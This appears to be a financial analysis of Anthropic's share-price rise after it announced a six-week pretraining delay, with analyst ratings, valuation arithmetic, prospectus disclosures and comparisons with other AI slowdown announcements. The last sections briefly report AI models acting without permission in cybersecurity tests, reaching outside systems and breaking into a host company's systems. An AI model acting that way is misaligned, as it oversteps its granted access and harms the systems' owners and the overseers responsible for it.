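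The same method would work for the cryptography news. Reuters records the minute each story goes out, so a researcher could compare Anthropic's price with Cloudflare's and Palo Alto's just before and after the report of a planned announcement. The news probably lifted Anthropic if all three prices jumped together, and probably did not if only the security companies moved. Prices after 6:01 pm would show how investors responded once they learned the attack was theoretical.

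Precise times would also help explain the late rise. Reuters' market report, published at 3:48 pm, gives Anthropic's price as $102, but five minutes later the shares were at about $107.50. Reuters' price was probably out of date. If it was current, the shares gained more than $5 in five minutes, which would suggest sudden news or a very large order. Many index funds buy in the closing auction, so its records would show how much of the day's demand came from them.

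Even these records could not separate the effect of the delay from that of the proposed law. January may provide a clearer test if Anthropic extends the delay then and announces nothing else that day, because investors would be reacting only to the slowdown.

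## What analysts and investors said about the delay

Ygal Arounian, who covers Anthropic for the brokerage Wedbush, told clients in a note that he did not expect "material impacts" to revenue from the delay. MarketWatch reported the note on 1 December. Arounian thought investors had already allowed for short delays, given Anthropic's track record, but warned that longer delays could change that.

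If he is right, the announcement should hardly have moved the shares, because news that investors already expect doesn't change what they will pay. His view therefore suggests that other news caused most of Monday's rise.

Anthropic had delayed models before. It had held Mythos back for four months, and it had disclosed in its prospectus an earlier pretraining delay of more than a month, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Investors could therefore have allowed for another delay, even without knowing when it would come.

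Arounian's forecast also left room for some lost sales, because "material" in finance means large enough to affect an investor's decision. A company can lose ground to its rivals long before its revenue falls, so he and Amodei, who called the six weeks "very substantial", could both be right. Amodei was answering critics who say Anthropic is not a safe company, so he had reason to stress the sacrifice, while Arounian, who had recommended the stock only a week earlier, had reason to play down the delay's effect.

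In MarketWatch's account, he did not say how long a delay would have to last to hurt revenue. The answer may soon matter, since Anthropic could extend this delay in January.

### Ratings and price targets

Arounian began covering Anthropic on 23 November, the third day of trading. He rated it "Outperform", meaning he expected it to beat the market, and set a price target (an estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in a year) of $120. According to EconoTimes' *Wedbush Initiates Anthropic Coverage With Outperform Rating, Sets $120 Target* (2026), he based his case on Claude, the productivity that businesses might gain from AI, and spending by the large cloud companies. A six-week delay to a future model does little to weaken that case as long as customers keep buying the current ones.

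The same article puts his target 37% above the "most recent close" of $87.64, but that price was about a week old when the article was published, after trading ended on 30 November. The target was only 13% above that day's close, and the shares passed the target on 3 December.

Rob Oliver of the investment bank Baird began covering the stock with a buy rating in the week of the announcement. His target was 13% above the price on 1 December, or roughly $124. He called Anthropic a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears" and advised growth investors to "own the leader". He argued that investors had become too pessimistic about AI. He expected AI adoption to grow strongly in the coming year and thought Anthropic would benefit. Part of his reasoning was that businesses like its products and customers quickly take up its new models, which often lead performance rankings. *Blick auf 2027*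 (2026), a German market report, also links Baird's optimism to business customers.

MarketWatch reports no comment from Oliver on the delay. He may have written most of his note before the announcement, since an analyst's first report on a company usually takes weeks to prepare. But his argument depends more on new models than Arounian's does. If customers choose Anthropic because its latest model is the best available, a long delay would weaken the case for buying the shares.

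Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives & Co. published a note on the day of the announcement. He predicted that Anthropic's shares would reach $120 by the end of the year and cited the company's rapid revenue growth, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports.

| Firm and analyst | Date | Rating or forecast | Main reasons |
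|---|---|---|---|
| Wedbush, Ygal Arounian | 23 Nov | Outperform, target $120 | Claude, business productivity, cloud spending |
| Canaccord | By 24 Nov | Positive | |
| Oppenheimer | By 24 Nov | Positive | A large jump in revenue |
| Yorkville Ives & Co., Dan Ives | 30 Nov | $120 by year end | Revenue growth |
| Baird, Rob Oliver | By 1 Dec | Buy, target about $124 | Business customers, adoption of new models |

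Dina gave the dates for Canaccord and Oppenheimer and reported that the highest target among the first three brokers was $150. *Wachstumsschub für Anthropic* (IT-Times, 2026) gives Oppenheimer's reason.

MarketWatch reported that, on 1 December, at least a dozen of the analysts tracked by the data company FactSet rated Anthropic a buy, three were neutral and none recommended selling. Moadel gave a similar count the next day, with three "strong buy" ratings, eleven "buy" and three "hold". The average price target was $131.09, about 19% above the share price at the time.

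The lack of sell ratings means little, because analysts rarely issue them. Across large American companies, only about one rating in twenty is a sell. At that rate, 17 analysts would issue no sell ratings about 40% of the time. The share of positive ratings, 14 out of 17, is more unusual, but at least three of those ratings predate the delay, so they can't be a judgement on it. Still, by the day after the announcement, no analyst in FactSet's records had responded to it with advice to sell.

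### Conflicts of interest

Analysts have a reason to praise a stock if their firm earned fees for selling it to the public. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerages, restricts what these firms can publish in its Rule 2241. An underwriter of an initial public offering (one of the banks that buy the shares from the company and resell them) may not publish research on the company for at least ten days afterwards. Many underwriters wait 25 days, the period in which dealers must give buyers a prospectus. The rule also bars firms from promising favourable research to win business. In each report, a firm must disclose whether it managed a share offering for the company in the past year and whether it expects to seek banking fees from the company in the next three months.

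Wedbush, Canaccord and Oppenheimer all published within six days of Anthropic's offering, before the waiting period for underwriters had ended, so they were probably not underwriters. Baird's timing fits either possibility. The list of underwriters in the prospectus would confirm which firms took part. The ten-day waiting period ended over the weekend before the announcement, so 30 November was the first trading day on which an underwriter could have published. If any did so that morning, their recommendations may have added to the rise.

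The 25-day period ends on 13 December, so the banks that follow the longer custom will start publishing from the next day. Favourable ratings from them would be weak evidence about the delay.

Firms outside the offering have conflicts too. They earn commissions when clients trade, and their analysts value access to a company's executives. They may also hope to win banking business from Anthropic, which may well need to raise more money. It had about $900 billion in future spending commitments in September, according to AiSeek. These conflicts don't make Arounian's forecast wrong, but an analyst who had just recommended the stock had more reason to call the delay harmless than harmful.

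### How journalists and commentators explained the rise

Journalists connected the rise with safety more readily than analysts did. 정 wrote that, according to market analysis, the safety measures had increased trust in Anthropic. 정 named nobody who held this view and gave no source for the suggestion that bargain hunters had also bought the stock.

Headlines in Europa Press (*Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa*, 2026) and Fortune linked the gain to the delay. The Fortune story, by Nolan, quotes no investor or analyst. Nitzberg's *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (2026) instead paired the rise with Amodei's call for legislation. According to AiSeek's summary, the New York Post reported that investors were expecting news about encryption.

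These articles show which events reporters noticed, but they are poor evidence of why people bought the shares. Nitzberg's story first appeared before noon in New York and Europa Press's before 2 pm, so both outlets were explaining a price that was still moving. Reporters in that position usually look for the most prominent news about the company. These reporters had all seen the same essay and share price, so the several headlines that mention the delay are not independent evidence.

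Safety could plausibly attract business customers, because a bank or hospital that gives an AI system access to confidential records has reason to prefer a careful supplier. In MarketWatch's account, Oliver stressed Anthropic's popularity with businesses alongside the adoption of its models, but did not mention safety. Better evidence for a link would be customers who cited the delay when they signed a contract, or a rise in orders that began after it.

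The facts fit poorly with another possible explanation, that the delay signalled a strong model. On this view, a company might spend six weeks protecting its next set of weights because it expects them to be unusually valuable, and might give up part of its lead because it feels secure. MarketWatch attributes no such argument to Arounian or Oliver. Anthropic had not begun pretraining the model, so it had no results from the full run, though it could have learned something from smaller experiments. Amodei also described the leading American companies as only a few months apart, which makes it less likely that Anthropic felt secure in its lead.

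Investors might also have expected regulation to favour companies already leading the industry. Anthropic can afford the audits and tests that Amodei wants the law to require, while a new competitor might struggle to pay for them. Nitzberg's headline connects the rise and the proposal only by their timing, which isn't evidence of who would benefit from the law.

EconoTimes' *Cramer Says Nvidia Gain, Anthropic Rebound Challenge AI Spending Doubts* (2026) reported on 29 November that Jim Cramer, a presenter on the business channel CNBC, thought Friday's 11% rebound challenged doubts about spending on AI and data centres. After Monday's rise, according to AiSeek, he said the stock's performance challenged pessimism about whether companies that build AI models can create lasting economic value. He interpreted both days in much the same way, without involving the essay, although Anthropic announced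 the delay only on Monday. His explanation covers Friday's gain, which the delay cannot explain, but that doesn't prove him right, since a commentator can attribute almost any rise to returning confidence.

### Sceptics

Investors who doubted that Anthropic was worth its price mostly worried about things other than the delay. Before the announcement, Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management told Reuters that the offering had probably been overpriced, as Dina reported. Anthropic was then worth roughly 40 times its sales over the previous year. Steve Eisman, an investor who hosts a markets podcast, worried that the large cloud companies depend on two unprofitable AI developers for revenue, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Steve Eisman on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement and AI Market Risk* (2026).

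In the summary of his 2 December article, Moadel listed other reasons for doubt: the stock's early fall below $100, the chief financial officer's sale of $75 million in shares, and the possibility that insiders would sell many more when their lock-ups ended.

Fiona Cincotta of the brokerage StoneX commented more directly on speed. She told Reuters, in a comment that Dina quotes, that a slowdown in building data centres could affect "the speed at which Anthropic can develop". She said this six days before the announcement, and she was describing a slowdown that the company would not have chosen. Still, she treated slower development as a risk to the company. An investor who agrees should also see the six-week delay as harmful, unless the security work is worth at least as much as the lost time.

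In *Two Anthropics*, a blog post that also predates the delay, Dubach took the view that safety in general costs a company something. In the scenario Dubach considered most likely, safety "remains a competitive constraint". Dubach recommended judging Anthropic's revenue prospects separately from its founding belief that a safety-minded lab could lead its rivals to raise their standards. On this view, the delay would be a cost even if the shares rose, because the company might have been worth still more without it.

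The German article *Aufgrund von Sicherheitsbedenken verschiebt Anthropic den Start des Vortrainings* (2026) treated the delay itself as a mild drawback, suggesting that people hoping for further rapid progress from Anthropic's models might be a little disappointed. Its headline also noted that enthusiasm had returned to the stock market, so the writer evidently saw no contradiction between a delayed model and a higher share price.

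### No penalty is different from a reward

Arounian's comment supports the claim that investors did not punish Anthropic for a short delay, but not the stronger claim that they rewarded it by valuing the company more highly than they would have without the delay.

Investors may have rewarded the delay slightly for ordinary business reasons. Keeping the weights from thieves protects future sales, and investors may have valued that protection more than the six weeks lost. An analyst who agreed could have raised a revenue forecast or price target and cited the delay, but MarketWatch reports no such change by Arounian or Oliver.

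The delay could explain all of the 14.4 points by which Anthropic's shares beat the Nasdaq Composite only if investors decided that six weeks of security and alignment work made the company worth about a seventh more, which would be a very large reward. Arounian expected no material change in revenue. His forecast will be hard to test until the next model goes on sale and Anthropic's customers can compare it with whatever its rivals have released in the meantime.

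## What the prospectus had disclosed and what six weeks could cost

Investors had reason to expect delays, because Anthropic had disclosed one five weeks before the essay. On 26 October it filed its prospectus, the legal document in which a company selling shares to the public describes its business and risks. In it, Anthropic revealed that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026).

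Anthropic had decided that it needed better defences against anyone trying to copy the model's weights. In the prospectus, the company did not name the model, date the delay or say whether the launch was also postponed, but it warned that security interruptions could delay revenue and weaken its competitive position. EconoTimes covered the disclosure again on 19 November, the day trading began, so investors could learn of it without reading the prospectus of about 300 pages.

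### Whether it was the same delay

The delay in the prospectus looks a lot like the one Amodei announced on 30 November. Both held up the pretraining of a new frontier model, and Anthropic gave the security of the weights as a reason for both. The six weeks announced in November also fit the prospectus's description of the earlier delay as "more than a month".

The dates fit less well. Amodei's delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January, so that run was not yet late on 26 October. EconoTimes wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining "for more than a month", which, taken literally, means the run should have begun by late September. Radar Digital's wording, "by more than a month", would also fit a decision made in October to postpone the November run.

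Securities law narrows the possibilities a little. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company if its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, omitted an important fact when it took effect. Anthropic's took effect on 18 November, according to its pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). If the company had already decided by then to postpone the November run, either this was the delay the prospectus disclosed or the company thought six weeks too short to matter to investors. Otherwise, it decided in the last twelve days of the month.

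The reported disclosure seems slightly more likely to refer to a separate, earlier delay, mainly because it mentions only theft, while Amodei also gave alignment as a reason. But the evidence is thin. If there was only one delay, the most widely reported fact of 30 November was five weeks old. If there were two, investors learned that Anthropic was willing to delay models repeatedly, which could matter more to them than any single delay.

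### What was new on 30 November

When investors partly expect a piece of news, its announcement moves the share price less because the price already reflects some of the effect. Suppose a delay would make a share worth $10 less, and investors think there is a 60% chance of a delay. The price is already $6 lower than it would be if they were sure there would be no delay. When the company announces the delay, the price falls by the remaining $4.

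In October, for example, Anthropic had told investors that its revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter, much more slowly than before. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated from prediction markets that the news lowered Anthropic's value by only about 4%, because people already knew the company had been through a difficult period.

The essay did contain new information. The table compares it with what investors could have known beforehand.

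| Subject | Public before 30 November | New in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A delay of more than a month to an unnamed model | The next model delayed from November to January, possibly longer |
| Reason | Theft of weights | Alignment as well as security |
| Staff | | More than 100 technical employees moving to safety and security work |
| New models in research | A plan to use AI to improve AI | A 14-day wait before a new frontier model does such work |
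| Products | A warning that safety could delay revenue | Some launches already postponed |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic's commitment to admit them | |
| Regulation | A call for governments and industry to control the pace of AI | An outline of a federal law |

Anthropic's willingness to act alone may have been the biggest surprise. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would let in outside evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An investor who agreed with him would have been less prepared for the essay than Arounian, the Wedbush analyst who thought the share price already allowed for short delays.

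The 14-day wait should have interested that investor even more than the delay. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan was to "close the loop" by using its models to build better ones, and the company claimed it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. The wait slows that work, and the proposed law would slow it further. If investors believed the prospectus, they had grounds to sell when they read the essay, although the law would restrain Anthropic's rivals too.

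### Putting the mission before profit

Anthropic had also warned shareholders that it might put other interests ahead of theirs. It is a public benefit corporation, and according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

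This makes a delay hard to challenge in court. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law protects directors who strike this balance if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the outcome and reach a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. A six-week delay for security would easily pass that test.

Shareholders can't vote the delay down either. The seven co-founders control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz noted that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thought looked more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The founders therefore have more say than the trust over whether Anthropic slows down.

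Public shareholders who disliked the delay could do little except sell. They couldn't force Anthropic to start the run early, but selling would lower the share price, making it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reducing the value of its employees' stock.

The prospectus contained about 90 pages of risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Two of these risks apply directly to the delay. Anthropic warned that safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than its competitors' and affect its revenue growth. It also warned that its directors' wider duties might conflict with its financial performance and reduce the value of the shares sold to the public.

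Investors usually learn little from such warnings, because companies list almost every conceivable risk to protect themselves from lawsuits. The events Anthropic disclosed were more informative. Besides the pretraining delay, it reported that four of its models had gained access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after someone mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then suspended some of those tests and paused some of the reinforcement learning it considered riskier. Before they bought shares, investors therefore had two examples of the company interrupting its work for safety or security.

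Moadel listed Anthropic's governance among the risks to its shares a week before the essay. If other investors agreed, they may have paid less for the shares because they expected the company to hold itself back. That discount would also be a commercial penalty, but it would already be part of the $83 offer price, so it would not show up on 30 November. There is no obvious sign of a discount, since demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell the shares above the price range it first proposed.

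### Revenue, costs and cash

Anthropic was growing very quickly but less quickly than before. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reported revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Anthropic added the third quarter's results to the prospectus on 2 November, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue had reached $17 billion. Growth had therefore slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

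The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributed the loss to $5 billion of computing power Anthropic had rented on short-term contracts. In October, investors had heard that the company was profitable, but only on an "adjusted" basis, which leaves out some costs.

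*Investors Disturbed by Anthropic's Financial Data* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that slower growth led some investors, who had expected Anthropic to be worth about $2 trillion, to consider $1.5 trillion instead. That drop is much larger than the 4% Mowshowitz saw in prediction markets. The two are hard to reconcile, except that the larger figure came from only some investors. Both suggest that Anthropic's value depends heavily on how fast it will grow, so a delay would do the most damage if it slowed growth for a long time.

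Mowshowitz partly blamed the weak quarter on the quality of Anthropic's models. Customers had disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The quarter is the best evidence in Anthropic's own record that it loses sales when it falls behind on quality, though Mowshowitz also mentioned claims that demand is seasonally weaker in the third quarter. Anthropic had released a newer flagship only three weeks before 30 November, so the delay was unlikely to cause another weak quarter soon.

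Anthropic could easily afford to wait. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing. The public offering raised $93.5 billion, including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy, which the widely reported $81 billion leaves out. About $2 billion of this went to selling shareholders. With the $26 billion private sale, Anthropic would have had nearly $250 billion, before fees and whatever it has spent since. That still covers little more than a quarter of the $895.4 billion in spending commitments in its amended filing.

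### Whether a delay saves computing costs

If Anthropic postpones a training run and trains the same model in January, it pays roughly the same bill six weeks later. The saving is the return it can earn on the money in the meantime, which at 10% a year would be about $55 million on a bill of $5 billion.

Even that assumes Anthropic can postpone paying for the computing power. If it has already reserved the machines, it has to pay for them whether it uses them or not. Some may also be unavailable while the company sets up its new restricted clusters.

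But the pretraining machines don't have to stand idle. If Anthropic can use them to serve customers, it can sell more of its current models or rent less computing power on short-term contracts, on which it spent $5 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, six weeks of short-term contracts would cost about $2.3 billion. Anthropic is unlikely to save close to that much, because the pretraining machines would have to replace nearly all of the rented capacity, and some of them are needed for the smaller experiments that are continuing.

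The January run might also produce a better model for the same money, because the data will be cleaner and the researchers may learn something useful while they wait. But the more than 100 employees moving to safety work will have less time to improve the run. Anthropic has published too little about its computing costs to show whether the delay saves money overall, but any saving or waste is unlikely to be large for a company worth more than $1 trillion.

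### The cost of waiting six weeks

Money that arrives later is worth less today. Investors express this with a discount rate, the yearly return they demand for waiting and taking risks. At a rate of 10%, $1.10 due in a year is worth $1 now.

Suppose the delay makes all of Anthropic's future profits arrive six weeks late but changes nothing else. The company's value then falls by

1 − 1.10^(−6/52) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1%.

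That is about $13 billion, or $1 a share, on the value of about $1.23 trillion before the announcement. (The larger share count, which includes potential shares, gives about $18 billion but the same $1 a share.) A higher discount rate would be reasonable for such a risky company, but even at 20% the fall is only 2.1%.

Assuming that all profits arrive late is too pessimistic, because Anthropic is still selling its current models and expects to make up some of the lost time. If the delay affects only half of the company's value, the loss is about half as large.

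| Effect of the delay | Fall in value | In dollars | Per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of profits arrive six weeks late | 0.3% | $3.4 billion | $0.25 |
| Half of profits arrive six weeks late | 0.5% | $6.7 billion | $0.50 |
| All profits arrive six weeks late | 1.1% | $13.5 billion | $1.00 |
| All profits arrive twelve weeks late | 2.2% | $26.8 billion | $2.00 |
| All arrive six weeks late, and rivals take 2% for good | 3.1% | $37.8 billion | $2.82 |
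| All arrive six weeks late, and rivals take 5% for good | 6.0% | $74.3 billion | $5.55 |
| All arrive six weeks late, and rivals take 10% for good | 11.0% | $135 billion | $10.09 |

Some profits might be lost rather than delayed. If a rival's next model will overtake Anthropic's on a fixed date, launching six weeks late means six fewer weeks in the lead. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If the new model would have raised that by a fifth, six weeks without it would cost about $1.6 billion in revenue, or 0.13% of the company's value. Revenue may be several times higher by the time the model is ready, but the loss would still be well under 1% of the company's value.

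### If rivals keep the customers

The cost is much higher if customers leave and never return. Permanently losing just over 1% of future profits would cost Anthropic as much as receiving all of them six weeks late. If rivals took 5% of those profits, the loss and the delay together would reduce Anthropic's value by about $74 billion.

The length of the delay therefore matters less than whether customers who leave during it come back. A software developer can often switch to another AI model in an afternoon, and switch back just as easily when Anthropic catches up. A bank that has spent a year building one company's model into its systems is less likely to move. That protects Anthropic's existing business, but it also makes any large customer that chooses a rival during the delay harder to win back.

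Fast growth makes this risk more serious. At the third quarter's growth rate, a company six weeks behind schedule would have about 16% less revenue on any given date than planned. If the market keeps growing and Anthropic eventually reaches the same size, the delay still costs only the 1.1% from waiting. But if most businesses are choosing a long-term supplier this year, part of that 16% gap could become permanent.

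Rivals might also slow down. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Anthropic wants other AI companies to follow its example. If they all waited six weeks, none would gain customers from the others, and the delay would only postpone each company's profits.

The value of the security work can be set against these losses. Suppose theft of the next model's weights would cost Anthropic a fifth of its value, because a competitor could offer the same model without paying to develop it. The delay would then break even if it made theft about 5.5 percentage points less likely. Nobody outside the company can say whether six weeks of work would achieve that, but the figure isn't absurdly high. An investor could reasonably expect the delay to slightly increase or slightly reduce Anthropic's value.

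The 1.1% cost of waiting was too small to identify in Anthropic's share price, which was moving by at least 6.1% on a typical day. A researcher would need about 125 similar announcements to detect an average effect of 1.1%. Even for a calmer stock that typically moves 2% a day, it would take about 13.

The delay would have to last about 16 months for waiting alone to cost 12%, twice the typical daily change. Permanently losing a tenth of future profits to rivals would cost almost as much. Even a loss of that size could have gone unnoticed on a day with as much other news as 30 November.

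## How markets took other AI slowdown announcements

Chip shares fell around the world on Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called on the whole AI industry to slow down. They rose on 30 November, when he announced that Anthropic was delaying a model. Several other AI slowdown announcements in 2026 help to show which kinds worried investors.

| 2026 | What slowed | Legally required? | What prices did | Other news |
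|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | General release of Claude Mythos | No | Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June | Annualised revenue rose fivefold in five months |
| June | Access to Mythos, under US export restrictions | Yes | Optical and memory shares fell | Chip prices looked stretched |
| August | Some OpenAI training, for two weeks | No | Nvidia fell, then jumped 8.7% | Nvidia's sales forecast |
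| 1 September | Some Anthropic training, for several weeks | No | Nvidia was slightly higher by 4 September | Nvidia's sales forecast |
| 14 September | Nothing yet, but Amodei urged the whole industry to slow | No | Chip index fell almost 6% | Oil, interest rates, OpenAI's postponed listing |
| 30 November | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | No | Anthropic rose 15.86% | Encryption news, recovery in AI shares |

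### The fall of 14 September

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that this did not mean halting training. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was admitting outside evaluators. Amodei wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to then seek a global agreement. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, supported him over the weekend.

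Asian markets opened first, and Reuters' *AI-linked Asian stocks slump after top lab CEOs call for slowing down* (2026) described sharp falls in early trading. European and US markets followed. Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), the Associated Press's closing report, also linked the falls to the warnings. Chip and AI hardware makers lost more than $500 billion in market value worldwide, according to a preliminary count in Fan's *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎* (2026). Nvidia alone lost $176.6 billion, according to Zheng's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026).

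The table combines figures from these reports with morning prices for the large cloud and internet companies, taken from *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026).

| Type of company | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia −3.4%, AMD −4.4%, Broadcom −4.8%, Micron −5.3%, SK Hynix −6.4%, Infineon −7.7% |
| Suppliers to chipmakers | ASML −7.3%, ASM International −10%, Aixtron −11.2%, Soitec −12.6% |
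| Power equipment for data centres | Siemens Energy, more than −8% |
| Large buyers of chips, late morning | Alphabet almost +2%, Microsoft +1.6%, Meta +1.4%, Amazon −1.6% |
| Software | Autodesk +7.8%, Intuit +5.5%, Adobe +5.3% |
| Broad indexes | S&P 500 −0.5%, Nasdaq Composite −0.6% |

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was down almost 6% in the late morning, and Fan gives the same figure for the day. The index may have recovered slightly by the close, since AMD's loss shrank from at least 5% in the morning to 4.4%.

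*U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (Choe, Roytburg and Xinhua, 2026) reports gains in software, the large internet companies and health care, but none in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity companies had some reason to gain, since Amodei had warned of swarms of AI agents taking over the internet, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said the week before that cybersecurity would probably be AI's next big use.

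Anthropic and OpenAI were both still private, so they had no share price to show what investors thought the call would cost them. SpaceX is the closest to a direct test, because it was listed, part of its business is AI, and its chief executive had just endorsed a slowdown. Its shares fell 2%, about 1.4 percentage points more than the Nasdaq Composite. That is a small move for a company that also earns money from rockets and satellites, and it could easily be chance.

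SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell much further, by 10.7%. But Altman had told Fortune that weekend that OpenAI would probably not list its shares until 2027, so SoftBank would have to wait longer to sell any of its stake on the stock market. The longer wait could explain much of the fall, regardless of any slowdown in AI.

### What else was happening that day

Investors had plenty of other bad news. Brent crude rose to $105.68 a barrel after an attack on a Saudi pipeline. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday at 88%, according to Xinhua.

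Chip shares were also already unsteady. Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026) reported in July that a fund of 30 chip companies had fallen 20% since 22 June, which the market analyst John Roque attributed to extreme prices. In September, Nvidia lost about 5% in the four sessions before Amodei's essay, judging by Zheng's figures. Several AI researchers had already issued their own warnings, which may have caused some of that decline, but it may also have had nothing to do with safety.

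Oil and interest rates do not explain very well which shares rose and which fell. Higher rates usually hurt software companies too, because investors value them for profits far in the future. Yet Autodesk, Intuit and Adobe all rose by more than 5%. Choe notes that these companies had fallen earlier because investors feared that AI competitors would undercut them. A slower AI industry would give them more time. More shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, which also suggests that investors were reacting to something specific to AI.

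OpenAI's postponed listing is harder to rule out. A company that raises less money can buy less computing power, so the news could have hurt chipmakers even if nobody had mentioned safety.

### Why chipmakers fell while their customers rose

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt companies that sell AI infrastructure much more than those that buy it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building data centres if AI keeps improving quickly, but if progress slows, they can stop building and keep earning money from the ones they already have. Their revenue could continue to rise while their spending fell. He compared this with Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged.

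The closing prices support him. The S&P 500's communication services sector, which Alphabet and Meta dominate, gained 2.79%, so the two companies' shares probably rose further after the morning.

The losses among chipmakers' suppliers are also consistent with this. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, lost more than twice as much as Nvidia. Chipmakers order machines mainly to expand production, so if demand for chips stops growing, they need few new machines even if they sell as many chips as before.

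Dan Ives, the analyst who later predicted that Anthropic's shares would reach $120, disagreed that spending was in danger. He wrote that Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, and that Chinese companies were not slowing down. In a note that Fan quotes, Deutsche Bank similarly found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their competitors kept investing. Chip shares would have had little reason to fall if most investors had agreed.

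The research firm Bernstein also thought investors were worrying too much. According to Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026), it argued that slowing down is different from pausing, and that demand for AI chips now comes more from running models than from training them. That demand already exceeded supply. On this view, even if training did slow, chipmakers would still have plenty of customers as long as people kept using existing models.

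### One company's delay and an industry-wide slowdown

Luria's argument may explain why chip shares fell in September but not in November. A slowdown by the whole industry would reduce demand for chips, while a six-week delay at one company would hardly affect it.

The likely size of each effect supports this. Suppose Anthropic accounts for a tenth of Nvidia's profits and postpones all of its purchases by six weeks. If the delay reduces the value of those profits by 1.1%, as it would for Anthropic's own profits, Nvidia would lose about 0.1% of its value, too little to detect in its share price. The true effect would probably be smaller, because Anthropic needs chips to serve its customers during the delay.

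By the same calculation, Nvidia's 3.4% fall in September matches a delay of about four months in all of its profits. The fall would also make sense if investors saw a one-in-ten chance of a slowdown that would cut Nvidia's value by a third. Neither belief seems extreme for investors who had just heard the heads of three AI companies agree that the industry should slow down.

But Amodei asked for industry-wide limits in November too. The federal law he proposed would threaten chip demand at least as much as the proposals in his first essay. If investors had feared an industry-wide slowdown, as they did in September, chip shares should have fallen again.

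But by November the idea was no longer new, and investors knew that President Trump was hostile to it. He had responded on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Altman's and Musk's support was also new in September, and it made a joint slowdown look more plausible than Amodei could have alone. Alternatively, investors may have disliked the November proposal just as much, but the recovery already under way in AI shares may have hidden their reaction.

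In September, Luria doubted that any company was slowing down, because none had announced a moratorium on training. He thought either everyone would race or everyone would agree to slow. Investors sold chip shares over a proposal but bought them on the day a company delayed a training run. That makes sense if they cared how many companies would slow down and for how long, but much less sense if they disliked any sign of restraint.

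A better test would be a day when OpenAI or Google joined Anthropic in a real delay. If the explanation is right, chip shares should fall that day, and fall more with each large developer that joins.

### The training pauses of August and September

Anthropic and OpenAI had both already paused some training that summer. In August, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed the pause in riskier reinforcement learning that its prospectus later mentioned. The pause lasted several weeks and affected unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Anthropic had also briefly suspended its own cybersecurity tests of those models.

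Claude had caused the trouble by acting without permission during such tests. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that, in one case, Claude Mythos 5 did so during a test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran. Anthropic used the pause to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which it tests models. Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic announced the pause.

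Both pauses were legally voluntary, but both followed accidents. Even if the companies had been listed, the accidents would have made investors' reactions harder to interpret than in November.

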